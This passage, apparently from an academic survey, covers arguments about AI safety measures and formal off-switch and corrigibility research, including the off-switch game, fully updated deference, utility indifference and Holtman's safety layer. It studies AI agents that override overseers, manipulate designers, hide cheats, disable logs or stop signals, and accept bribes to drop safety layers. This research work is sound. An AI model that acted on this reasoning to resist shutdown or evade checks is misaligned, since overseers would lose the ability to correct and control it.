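Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. The first, which they call bottlenecking, is that every measure depends at some point on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a physical device that cuts the power. This limits how reliable the measure can realistically be, while the required reliability keeps rising. In the invented example, if the late failure killed 8 billion people instead of 100 million, *p* would have to exceed 0.999875.

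They also describe a perfection barrier. Very good safety needs fine control, which doing damage does not, and each further improvement in safety is harder than the last. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again.

Equilibrium fluctuation is an objection to a reply an optimist might give, that more powerful AI will also be better at designing safety measures. Even if the power to protect and the power to harm grow at the same average rate, the power to harm will sometimes be ahead by chance. Superman may usually be stronger than Lex Luthor, but disaster comes on the first day Luthor is stronger. If both keep getting stronger, the disaster is worse the later that day comes.

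These are good reasons to expect safety measures to be imperfect, but that doesn't make failure certain within any particular period. With a constant 0.1% chance of failure each year, the chance of a failure within fifty years is about 5%, and it approaches certainty only over thousands of years. The objections also depend on AI continuing to become more powerful. If developers stopped increasing its power, the possible harm would stop growing too, and they would have a fixed standard of reliability to meet.

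### Mitigation

Mitigators accept that the climber will fall, so they put a net under her. They reject the Getting Worse premise because a high fall into a net may do less harm than a low fall onto rock. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nets depend on the same fallible people and devices. They add that undoing harm takes even finer control than preventing it. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing a rock, but flattening them is extremely difficult, and some harms, such as deaths, can't be undone.

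They also argue that mitigation may change the timing of failures. Suppose the damage from a failure equals the square of the year in which it occurs, so a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If mitigation makes a failure equally likely in year 1 or year 9, the average date is still year 5, but the average damage rises to (1 + 81)/2 = 41. This is because a failure in year 9 does 56 more units of damage than one in year 5, while a failure in year 1 does only 24 fewer. The arithmetic is right, but they don't show that real mitigation spreads failures out this way.

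Now suppose the bystander fixes handles to the rock. The handles make a fall less likely, and the climber can also grab them on the way down to slow herself. She climbs higher, but the expected injury may be smaller, and they concede that climbing with handles "could be a great idea".

An off switch is more like a handle than like chalk, because it may cut a disaster short as well as prevent one. Cappelen and colleagues list safe interruptibility, the design of agents that people can safely interrupt, as a mitigation strategy. If the laboratory's switch reduced the death toll of the late failure from 100 million to 10 million, *p* would have to exceed 0.9 rather than 0.99. That standard is still demanding, but engineers could at least try to find out whether they had met it.

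### Holism

Holists accept that a safety measure may make the first failure worse, but they judge the measure by everything that follows. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone can save only the village. They obviously should, even though the first attack would then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, because the total deaths would fall from 432,000 to 430,000.

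In this case, the Comparison premise is true, because saving the village makes the first attack bigger. Getting Worse is false, because the bigger first attack comes with fewer deaths overall. The case therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that Holism challenges the Comparison premise.

They answer that nobody can be as certain about AI as we are about the terrorist in the example. The destruction of the village might have led the town to protect itself. Saving people along the way might also bring the final catastrophe closer, because AI that seems safe attracts investment, which speeds up development. They agree that the balance is complicated, so the verdict against safety measures is unproved in cases of this kind.

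Other holists argue that a serious first failure teaches people more than a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. This reply isn't convincing, because the objection is that one climb can change the next. They admit they have no decisive answer to the extreme version of the objection, in which a failure bad enough to end all climbing is better than a mild one that doesn't. A last group holds that the benefits of AI would outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues call this a highly speculative gamble, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

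### Objections to the climber argument

A forum reader of Cappelen and colleagues asked whether the paper assumes its conclusion. This is a little unfair, because the premises leave open whether safety measures help, and someone who thinks failure is inevitable might never have noticed that its inevitability counts against delaying it. But the reader did identify the premise that needs the most support.

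Another reader objected that the main safety measure people are arguing for is to pause or halt development, and that the climb doesn't fit proposals like Yudkowsky's well. The objection is correct, and it limits the argument considerably, because a pause doesn't take the climber higher and so the Comparison premise doesn't apply to it. Cappelen and colleagues can accept this, since they list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support. Their argument is against using safety measures as a substitute for stopping.

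The published replies concern a related argument in *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. The paper examined four ways humanity might survive AI, including a worldwide ban on research into more powerful systems. It suggested that people should use AI accidents to win support for a ban. Preventing accidents could then raise the long-run risk by keeping the public complacent.

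Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, find this argument appealing but doubt that anyone may make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a benefit that might never come. They also doubt that doing so would work. Companies could describe a small accident as a technical fault they can fix, and after a very large one it might be too late to act. A deceptive AI might cause no accidents at all until it was powerful enough to win. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered that they had never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to put more effort into making policy in response to accidents that have happened.

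Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that two of the three philosophers who devised the climber thought experiment haven't shown that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity, since states also have conflicting goals and don't inevitably destroy one another. The two reply that they never claimed to prove that alignment will fail, only that there is a sizeable chance it will. That position is more defensible, but it also means that their estimate of the risk from AI doesn't rely on failure being certain.

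### A method that works on the first AI and fails on the second

The bystander in the climber example knows that the climber will fall. Thomas Cederborg, who has written several little-discussed forum posts on the subject, describes designers who don't know that their safety measure has stopped working.

In one thought experiment, an AI's designers have a method for making it corrigible. The AI refers every plan to them and carries it out only if all of them are fully informed and agree. The method also defines unacceptable influence, which the AI avoids, and acceptable explanation, which it may use to keep the designers informed.

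The developers first build a limited AI to hold off rival projects and buy time. The method works perfectly, and the AI's explanations are harmless because nothing in its design implies a particular final state of the world that it could argue for.

The designers then apply the same method to a second AI, which is meant to reorganise the world. Its goal implies a particular outcome, but nobody can calculate it, which is one reason they want the AI to be corrigible. Eventually the AI works out the outcome and explains it to them. It uses only acceptable explanations, but it is clever enough to leave them firmly convinced that they have a duty to bring this outcome about. They don't change their minds even when it tells them how it convinced them. They are now informed and unanimous, so the AI goes ahead.

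Cederborg thinks the result could be worse than extinction. His example of a bad goal is a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In this version, imaginary delegates represent everyone and bargain over what the AI will do. Cederborg argues that this gives extra influence to people who value hurting others, and the most to those who want to hurt others most. Nobody noticed this for years, even though the proposal was fairly prominent.

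Commenters objected that the second AI was never corrigible, since it influenced its designers in ways they wouldn't have wanted. They thought the designers needed more corrigibility. Cederborg agrees that the second AI wasn't corrigible, but he claims that the first one was, and that things would have gone better if nobody had invented the corrigibility method. The method's success on the first AI gave the designers time to build the second and false confidence in it. One commenter accepted this and restated it as a point about names, saying that if people call a technique "the corrigibility method", they may keep using it to make AIs that only seem corrigible.

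Cederborg also answered with a version that needs only one AI. When its designers order it to shut down all hardware that could run a powerful AI, it points out that human brains might count as such hardware and doesn't carry out the order, which is how they wanted it to behave. But the definition of acceptable explanation that worked for questions about hardware fails for questions about ethics. When the designers ask the AI to explain the moral theory behind the flawed version of CEV, it keeps explaining until they feel obliged to build that version.

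This is a harder version of the transfer problem. The laboratory's engineers know that results from 200 trials on one agent may not apply to the next, and they can run more. Cederborg's designers don't know they have assumed that the AI has no outcome to argue for, and they would have to discover that assumption. Repeating the old trials might not help, because the second AI would also refer every plan back to the designers.

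The case depends on an AI that can permanently change what its designers value while following the rules about explanation. Cederborg doesn't estimate how likely that is, and he accepts that a correct definition of acceptable explanation would prevent it. He also concedes that corrigibility, if feasible, might bring a large net gain in safety, and he tentatively guesses that progress on it makes outcomes worse than extinction significantly less likely. He uses the thought experiment to argue that corrigibility doesn't remove the need to examine the goal.

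### A veto that lets people reach the wrong goal

Cederborg's *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes a different measure, in which an improved version of some person, who understands everything that is going on, sees what the AI is about to do and can switch it off before it acts. Cederborg accepts that such a judge might catch a botched launch, but argues that designers who can survive their botched attempts can keep trying until they achieve exactly what they aimed for, which may be terrible.

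In an invented example, a launch without a judge has an 80% chance of going wrong, which does 10 units of harm whatever the goal. A successful launch does no harm if the goal is good and 100 units if it is bad. The judge blocks every launch that would go wrong but never blocks one because of its goal, so the designers try again until they succeed.

| | Goal is good | Goal is bad |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 8 | 28 |
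| Judge | 0 | 100 |

With these figures, the judge is worth having only if the chance that the goal is bad is below 10%. A judge who also recognised bad goals would remove the problem, as the proposal intends, but Cederborg's main argument is that designers can't count on getting one. The definition of how to turn an ordinary person into the improved one may contain the same mistaken assumption as the AI's goal, in which case the judge may be unable to see the mistake. In one of his examples, a faulty definition produces a mind that knows it didn't come from a human being. It dislikes the AI's goal but lets the launch go ahead because it feels it has no right to veto anything that humans have started.

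He also describes a simpler and possibly more likely failure. The judge keeps stopping the launch, and sensible designers conclude it must be faulty. They fear a rival is about to launch something worse, so they disable the judge. A laboratory could make the same mistake with any alarm that goes off often.

Cederborg compares the veto to the brakes on a car. Brakes prevent crashes, so they let a driver reach a place where something much worse than a crash happens. He adds that this is not a general argument against brakes, since most drivers are better off with them.

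### Time pressure from inside the project

A safety measure that gives people more time helps only if they use it. Cederborg imagines a group of people who keep enhancing their own intelligence, each generation more than the last. They build a limited AI that removes every outside threat and gives them as long as they like to decide what to build next. Then the newest generation notices that the enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they can vote to exclude that generation from the decision. Its members, who are the most persuasive people in the group, therefore have a strong reason to push for launching the existing proposal immediately, even though nobody has studied it properly.

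The details are far-fetched, and each one makes the story less likely. Cederborg includes them because a counterexample to the claim that buying time is enough has to be specific. In his plainer version, a population needs a two-thirds majority to launch an AI, and the side that has it loses a little support every year. That side may decide to launch now, before it loses its majority.

Cederborg also doubts that people clever enough to build such an AI would necessarily notice a flaw in its goal. Putting a man on the moon takes different skills from predicting how the moon programme will affect society. Similarly, building a switch that works is no evidence that the laboratory's engineers are good at recognising a bad objective.

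### False confidence as a cost

*Alignment Backfire* (2026) summarises some evidence from outside AI that people take more risks when they feel protected. In 1975 Sam Peltzman linked compulsory seatbelts to more aggressive driving, and later researchers reported rougher play in youth ice hockey where helmets were compulsory. Peltzman concluded that the riskier driving cancelled virtually all of the protection, so that safety rules for cars had not reduced road deaths. Even on his figures, though, the rules did no net harm, so this research doesn't show that safety measures usually make things worse.

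*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also notes that seatbelts can lead to riskier behaviour, and adopts the view from safety engineering that people can judge safety only in the context of use. In the laboratory, that context includes whatever the engineers do because they have the switch. Suppose they believe it prevents 90% of the harm their agent could do. They give the agent access to eight times as many systems, expecting 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 times the harm it would do with neither the switch nor the extra access. If the switch prevents only 50%, they get 8 × 0.5 = 4 times that harm. If they had known the true figure, they could have kept the switch and refused the extra access.

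Safety rules can also make the outcome worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a regulator, the creators of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it. In this model, weak safety rules backfire, but suitable standards for both creators and specialists raise safety and performance above what they would be with no regulation. Like the case of the handles, this is a reason to try improving a weak measure before removing it.

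Better information would help the laboratory and Cederborg's designers, but it wouldn't help the climber's bystander, who already knows that she will fall. He can decide whether she gets the chalk, but not whether she climbs. In all these cases, the measure does harm because of what it leads people to attempt. A laboratory that controls both the switch and the decision to build a stronger agent can install the switch and still decline to build the agent. It is in the bystander's position only if, once the switch is installed, it can't stop itself or others from building the agent.

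## Formal models of machines that learn their objective from people

A machine that is certain of its objective has little reason to let anyone stop it. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have therefore proposed leaving it uncertain. They formalise this as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a kind of "assistance game" in which the machine must maximise a person's utility but has to infer that utility from what the person does. If the person orders the machine to stop, the order is evidence that it has misjudged what the person wants. A laboratory might then feel able to continue with an imperfect objective, because the machine would treat that objective as a guess.

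### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the idea to a single decision. A machine is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the machine has only a set of probabilities for it. The machine has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
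- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so on average waiting does at least as well as either alternative:

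E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two choices. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Even a machine that assigns a 99.9% probability to its action being good should wait, because waiting does no harm in itself and a rational person blocks only bad actions.

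The result depends on a link between the person's decision and U. If the switch went off at random, the machine would do at least as well by picking the better of acting and switching itself off.

### A person who sometimes makes mistakes

Suppose the laboratory rebuilds its coding agent along these lines. The agent has a repair ready, worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Installing it at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. The overseer makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the repair is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

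0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

which is above 0 as long as the overseer is wrong less than about 43% of the time. An agent with the right probabilities will wait for almost any overseer worth having.

Now let the agent wrongly believe that the repair is good with probability 0.99. The overseer's error rate is 5%.

| Choice | True average value | Value by the agent's estimate |
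|---|---|---|
| Install at once | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 5.3 | about 9.4 |

The agent overrides the overseer because it estimates that an overseer would lose about 0.5 by blocking good repairs and save only about 0.2 by blocking bad ones. The override actually turns an expected gain of 5.3 into an expected loss of 2.

The agent defers to this overseer when its confidence in the repair is between about 10% and 97%, and acts without waiting when its confidence is above that range. If its confidence stayed within the range in all 200 trials of the off switch, it would have deferred every time, and the engineers would have learned nothing about what it does at 99%.

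Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the extreme case, in which a machine that is certain of U has reason to wait only for a perfectly rational person. They don't regard every override as a fault. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also study a person whose mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

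Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The machine defers more when it is less certain about U and when the person's decisions track U more closely. It defers less as it assigns a higher probability to the action being very good.

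Later work shows that this pattern doesn't depend on the normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which models the person's communication with the machine, likewise finds that if the person is imperfectly rational, a machine without uncertainty will disable its switch.

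### An error that the machine cannot doubt

The agent in the example had a wrong probability, whereas *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) considers an error in the machine's reward formula. The machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error and the machine calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

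The faulty machine values the risky option at either 2 or 54, so it always prefers that option to the safe one. It can be properly uncertain about θ, and even learn θ perfectly from the person's orders, without changing its choice. In one case in twenty, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. These losses lower the person's expected result by 2.5, which leaves it at about −1 even if everything else goes as well as possible.

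Carey then gives the person an off switch that works after the machine has chosen but before the result arrives. The switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine treats an order to stop as more evidence about θ, and no value of θ makes stopping look better than continuing.

Hard-coding obedience to the switch does help. The person always orders the safe option. A working machine takes it, for a result of 1. A faulty machine takes the risky option anyway, which reveals the fault, and the person shuts it down for a result of 0. The average result is 0.9.

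The switch works until the machine finds a route to the risky result that bypasses the point where the switch operates. The faulty machine takes that route because it avoids the risk of shutdown. Carey tries giving the machine a reward of 100 for shutting down, but then a working machine shuts down too and the person gets nothing. He also tries balancing the two payoffs through utility indifference, which succeeds if the detour lowers the machine's payoff by 0.01 and fails if the detour raises it by 0.01.

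Carey concludes that the theorems about deference are no substitute for a working shutdown button. The theorems assume that the machine's model of reward is sound, but the button is meant for cases where something in the machine has gone wrong. He would make shutdown depend on one small module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously. The module should be able to override the rest of the system, which should have a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. These properties should hold even if the reward, the prior beliefs or the list of possible actions is wrong.

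He thinks such a system is quite feasible but doesn't construct one. Verifying the module's code would show that it can stop the machine, but not that the machine won't tamper with the module. Other researchers have therefore looked for designs that don't rely on uncertainty about the objective.

### Obedience declines as the machine learns

The off-switch game has only one decision, but *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and uses them to estimate what a person wants. The paper proves that if the person isn't perfectly rational, an ideal robot of this kind does better than one that always obeys. The robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying, so its obedience falls as it learns. Eventually it follows an order only when the order is the best available action.

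That is what an owner would want if the robot's model of the person were right. In the simulations, the person cared about ten features of each action. Robots whose models lacked some of these features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still eventually reached the best possible performance.

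Suppose the coding agent models its engineers as caring about passing tests and finishing quickly, but not about security. An engineer orders a slow repair that fixes a security hole but doesn't make any more tests pass. No weighting of speed and passing tests would justify that order, so the agent attributes it to human error and does something else.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first few orders (ten, in their simulation) while checking whether its model can explain each one. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying. This improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were.

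Carey found an error that the check would miss. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and the robot always carries out the bad one. When the person orders the good action, the model predicts the order perfectly. The robot passes the check and then does the wrong thing indefinitely, which means it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

The timing of the laboratory's 200 trials matters because engineers normally test a switch early, when a machine of this kind has learned the least and is most obedient. As it learns, its obedience should decline even if nothing is wrong, so a later refusal could mean either that it has learned what the engineers want or that it has learned the wrong thing.

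### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this limitation into a general objection.

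An AI might consider three utility functions equally likely to be right. It begins to pursue one, sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, and infers that this one is wrong. The other two remain equally likely. To use invented scores, a compromise between them would score 30 under whichever is right. If the AI shuts down, the programmers will pursue the right function themselves, less skilfully than an AI could, and score 60. The AI should therefore prefer shutdown to the compromise. But it could score 90 by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knows which function is right, and then pursuing that one.

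Designers might try to make the AI's uncertainty impossible to resolve. But if nothing people do can reveal the right function, the AI has no reason to expect them to pursue that function after a shutdown. It would do better to stay on and maximise the average of the two functions.

The objection matters most if the AI learns the wrong values. If it reliably learned what people value, an AI that resisted shutdown to finish learning might serve them well. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so it has a reason to ask people, but it has no doubt about the paperclips.

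Arbital adds that an AI may stop deferring before it has finished learning. If it can already predict what it will conclude from the evidence, it has reason to act on that conclusion now.

The argument applies only to an AI that can avoid shutdown and learn well without its overseers' cooperation. The laboratory's agent is sealed in a sandbox and may be unable to do either. A stronger successor might be able to do both, and the theory that explains why the present agent defers would then imply that the successor has a reason not to defer.

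### When the machine knows something the person does not

Even a machine with exactly the right objective may have reason to bypass the off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her operating system is either version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The machine has code that suits only one version, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

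| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| User has 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the machine always asks first, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average is highest, at 7/4, when the machine runs the code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for 2.0. The machine then acts in half of all cases without giving the user a chance to stop it, even though she is perfectly rational and it has exactly the same objective as she does.

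If the user knows everything the machine knows, the machine can always defer to her. If she doesn't, giving her more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions, the machine always asks when the user can see only the first digit of her version number, but it stops asking about one type of code when she can see the whole number. Letting the machine send her short messages can also reduce deference.

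These overrides raise the user's average payoff, so none of them harms her, but they make the laboratory's evidence harder to interpret. An agent that bypasses the switch may be acting on good private information or on a bad objective, and an overseer who lacks that information can't tell which.

### Mistaking means for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) identifies one way a machine that learns from people could come to be confidently wrong. People often choose things for what they lead to. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to be healthy. A machine confuses a means with an end if it attributes part of the value of health to the vegetables themselves.

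The example has three states. The machine starts in an ordinary state, which gives a reward of 0 per step and is hard to leave. From there it can reach a means state, which gives a reward of −1 per step, and then a goal state, which gives a large reward. The machine can stay in the means state indefinitely, but it returns to the ordinary state after one step in the goal state.

In a hypothetical example, a round trip takes 100 steps on average, the goal is worth 1,001, and the means is worth −1. Repeating the trip earns (1,001 − 1)/100 = 10 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is right except that it gives the means 20, only about 2% of the reward for the goal, instead of −1. Under the learned reward, a round trip earns about 10.2 per step and staying at the means earns 20, so the machine stays there permanently. The person then gets −1 per step, the worst average possible.

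Marklund and colleagues prove that in this three-state world any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, produces the worst result if the goal is valuable enough and the ordinary state is hard enough to leave. They also show that a common training method can cause the confusion. In this method, people compare short clips of behaviour. They choose partly according to what they expect to happen next, but the method interprets their choices as judgments of only what is in the clip. If each clip shows a single step, then even with unlimited data the method learns the long-run value of each state and treats it as the immediate reward. More evidence makes such a machine more confident in the wrong objective, and deference fails under that condition.

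The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of confusion to be too strict for real settings. They think the same danger arises more widely, in settings where the best states are hard to revisit and some intermediate state on the way to them is easy to revisit but has little value in itself. In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching the key.

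They apply the same reasoning to shutdown. If people want an agent to shut down, steps towards shutting down are a means to that end. An agent that has learned to value those steps for themselves could keep taking them without ever shutting down, which might look like cooperation in a short trial.

### How much doubt would be enough?

In all these models, the machine obeys the off switch because of what it has learned about the objective and about the person. A laboratory that suspects the objective is wrong therefore has to suspect the switch too, because one fault could make both fail. Successful trials of the switch are weak grounds for continuing the project, since they show only that the machine deferred given its confidence at the time and the actions it was considering.

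Defenders of the approach can answer that the machines fail because they are too certain. In the repair example, an agent that was 90% confident instead of 99% would value acting at 7 and waiting at 8.45, so it would wait. Carey's sign error can be addressed in the same way. Suppose the faulty machine gave some probability to the correct formula, and the person gave a mistaken order 1% of the time. An order to stop would then be strong evidence that the risky option is worth −50, and the machine would obey if it had given the correct formula a prior probability of just over 1%.

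This is a good reply, and it shows that a little doubt can make an agent much more willing to defer to a reliable overseer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* raises the question of whether designers could use what they know about people to choose prior beliefs that favour deference. Clark suggests another useful kind of doubt, in which an agent is sure of its goal but might still value oversight because it could make mistakes in pursuing it.

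But the machine's doubt has to include the actual error. A machine that gave the correct formula zero probability would ignore every order to stop, however uncertain it was about everything else. Carey objects that the machine would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, which could contain new errors.

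Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine produces less value when it is more uncertain about its objective than the evidence warrants, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A laboratory that wants a useful coding agent will therefore be tempted to remove some of the uncertainty that keeps the off switch working.

The laboratory can at least make its agent doubt the assumptions that the laboratory knows are wrong, such as that a rewritten test counts as a success. The laboratory could also plant errors, for example by reversing a sign in one copy's reward, and see whether that copy still stops. This would be a much better test than another 200 trials of the unaltered agent, but it would cover only the kinds of error the engineers thought to plant.

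## Formal designs that accept shutdown whatever their objective

An agent that accepts shutdown because it is unsure of its objective may refuse once it becomes sure. Several researchers have tried to design agents that would accept shutdown even if they were certain of a wrong objective. If such a design worked, the laboratory could still rely on the off switch when it suspected that its agent's objective was wrong.

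### Utility indifference

The oldest design balances the agent's payoffs so that it expects the same value whether or not anyone presses its shutdown button. Stuart Armstrong, then at the University of Oxford, set it out in a report that Arbital's *Utility indifference* calls the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem.

Soares and colleagues analysed a version with three steps. The agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. If they haven't, it scores the outcome by its ordinary objective, U<sub>N</sub>. If they have, it scores the outcome by U<sub>S</sub>, a function that rewards shutting down, plus an adjustment that depends on its first action *a*:

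f(*a*) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*]

The first term adds the value the agent would have expected to achieve without the button press, and the second subtracts the value it would expect to gain from the shutdown itself.

The coding agent in the earlier example hid its cheats because a shutdown would have lost it 100 test passes. Suppose U<sub>S</sub> now gives it 1 point for stopping cleanly. The adjustment is 100 − 1 = 99, so the agent expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. Hiding the cheats takes effort worth 2 passes and would leave it with 98, so it doesn't hide them. It also has no reason to spend effort provoking a shutdown. Once someone presses the button, the agent can no longer change the adjustment and can raise its score only by stopping cleanly. All of this holds even if test passes are the wrong thing to count.

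Problems arise when the agent builds things. For example, it might need helper programs on other machines, and making them obey a stop signal would leave it with one fewer pass.

| Helpers | Passes if nobody presses | Shutdown score if someone presses | Adjustment | Total if someone presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the signal | 99 | 1 | 98 | 99 |
| Ignore the signal | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

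The agent prefers helpers that ignore the signal, because the adjustment more than makes up for the failed shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove that it would make this choice however small the saving and however bad the failure. For the same reason, it wouldn't spend a moment repairing a broken switch. Arbital traces the fault to the minus sign in front of the value of shutting down, which means that the agent receives more compensation the worse its shutdown would go. (Harms's discarded formula also failed because of a term with a minus sign.)

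The agent also plans as though nobody will ever press the button, which can give it a reason to press the button itself. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, and the agent gives a press the same value it expects without one. It therefore values the arm at 10, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after every bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

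This fault may be fixable. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed that the agent reason as if something outside the world had set the button, which breaks the imagined link between the button and the coin. According to Arbital, such an agent might misjudge real situations because it would ignore actual connections between the button and other events. Soares and colleagues expected the agent's neglect of shutdown machinery to be harder to fix, since the method works by compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown.

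Some simpler learning agents have a similar indifference. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied Q-learning, a standard method that values each situation by the best action available in it. Interruptions don't lower that value, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid them. Sarsa, a related method, values situations by the rewards that followed, so an agent trained with it can learn to stay away from places where people interrupt it. A small change to Sarsa fixes this. However, Orseau and Armstrong considered only agents that can't reason about their own code or change it.

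Utility indifference also needs a definition of shutting down. If an agent is running heavy machinery on a building site, stopping everything at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the half-finished building first could keep part of the agent active for days. The same problem would arise if the coding agent were told to shut down halfway through moving a customer database.

### Holtman's safety layer

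Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tried to repair the neglect of shutdown machinery. In his example, an agent runs a car factory and receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people decide they want no more petrol cars and press a button, which changes the reward for each petrol car to −2. The agent can give up some production to lobby for an earlier or later press. In simulations, an agent with no adjustment lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. With an adjustment much like the one above, the agent never lobbied, and it switched to electric cars as soon as people pressed the button.

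Holtman argues that Soares and colleagues reached their pessimistic result partly because they treated the utility function as something outside the world that nothing can damage, so an agent has no reason to protect it. If the function is stored in a computer that someone could alter, the agent does have a reason to protect it, because a successor with a different function would produce outcomes that the current function scores lower.

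That argument covers the agent's own software but not the machines it will need after the button is pressed. In one simulation, the agent could give up one car at step 3 to prevent a later breakdown of electric car production. It kept the car, and after the breakdown it could produce nothing. Holtman adds a second term, which subtracts 10,000 points whenever the world is in a state from which shutdown behaviour would go badly. The size of this penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. With the extra term, the agent prevented the breakdown. It also gave a second assembly line a stop function, while the agent without the term was indifferent to whether that line had one.

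The term protects only what it measures. An agent that built a separate line for petrol engines would lose nothing by leaving out the stop function, because the reward counts finished cars. Holtman assumes that a capable agent would usually want to keep control of its helpers even so, because its plans might change. This is plausible, but it remains an assumption, and it concerns the same case in which utility indifference failed.

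A bad task objective can also defeat the layer directly. The simulated agent was willing to disable the button when doing so raised car production by 1%. The laboratory's agent might similarly turn off the logs because they slow down its tests. Holtman's remedy is to make the button hard to disable. For instance, overseers could send regular signed messages that allow the agent to continue, and the agent would treat a missing message as a press of the button.

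Outsiders could also bribe the agent to give up the layer. One simulated agent did so in return for six petrol cars. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raised the required bribe to about 5,000 cars. But Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make the agent devote extensive resources to protection against unlikely dangers such as meteorites, and would make it easier to blackmail.

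Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that a related method of Holtman's has difficulty when the world the agent reasons about includes the agent itself and the shutdown signals. Holtman's 2020 paper does place the reward function inside the world, but its main proof then requires that nothing else in the world react to which reward function the agent has. Holtman says an improved version of the agent avoids this condition.

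### Preferences that do not compare long runs with short ones

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asked which properties make an agent interfere with its shutdown button. He proved that, under fairly mild conditions, an agent that can influence the button will try to prevent a press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers a press. Agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. More patient agents will give up more now to influence a press later. To be sure that an agent leaves the button alone, a designer has to make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions.

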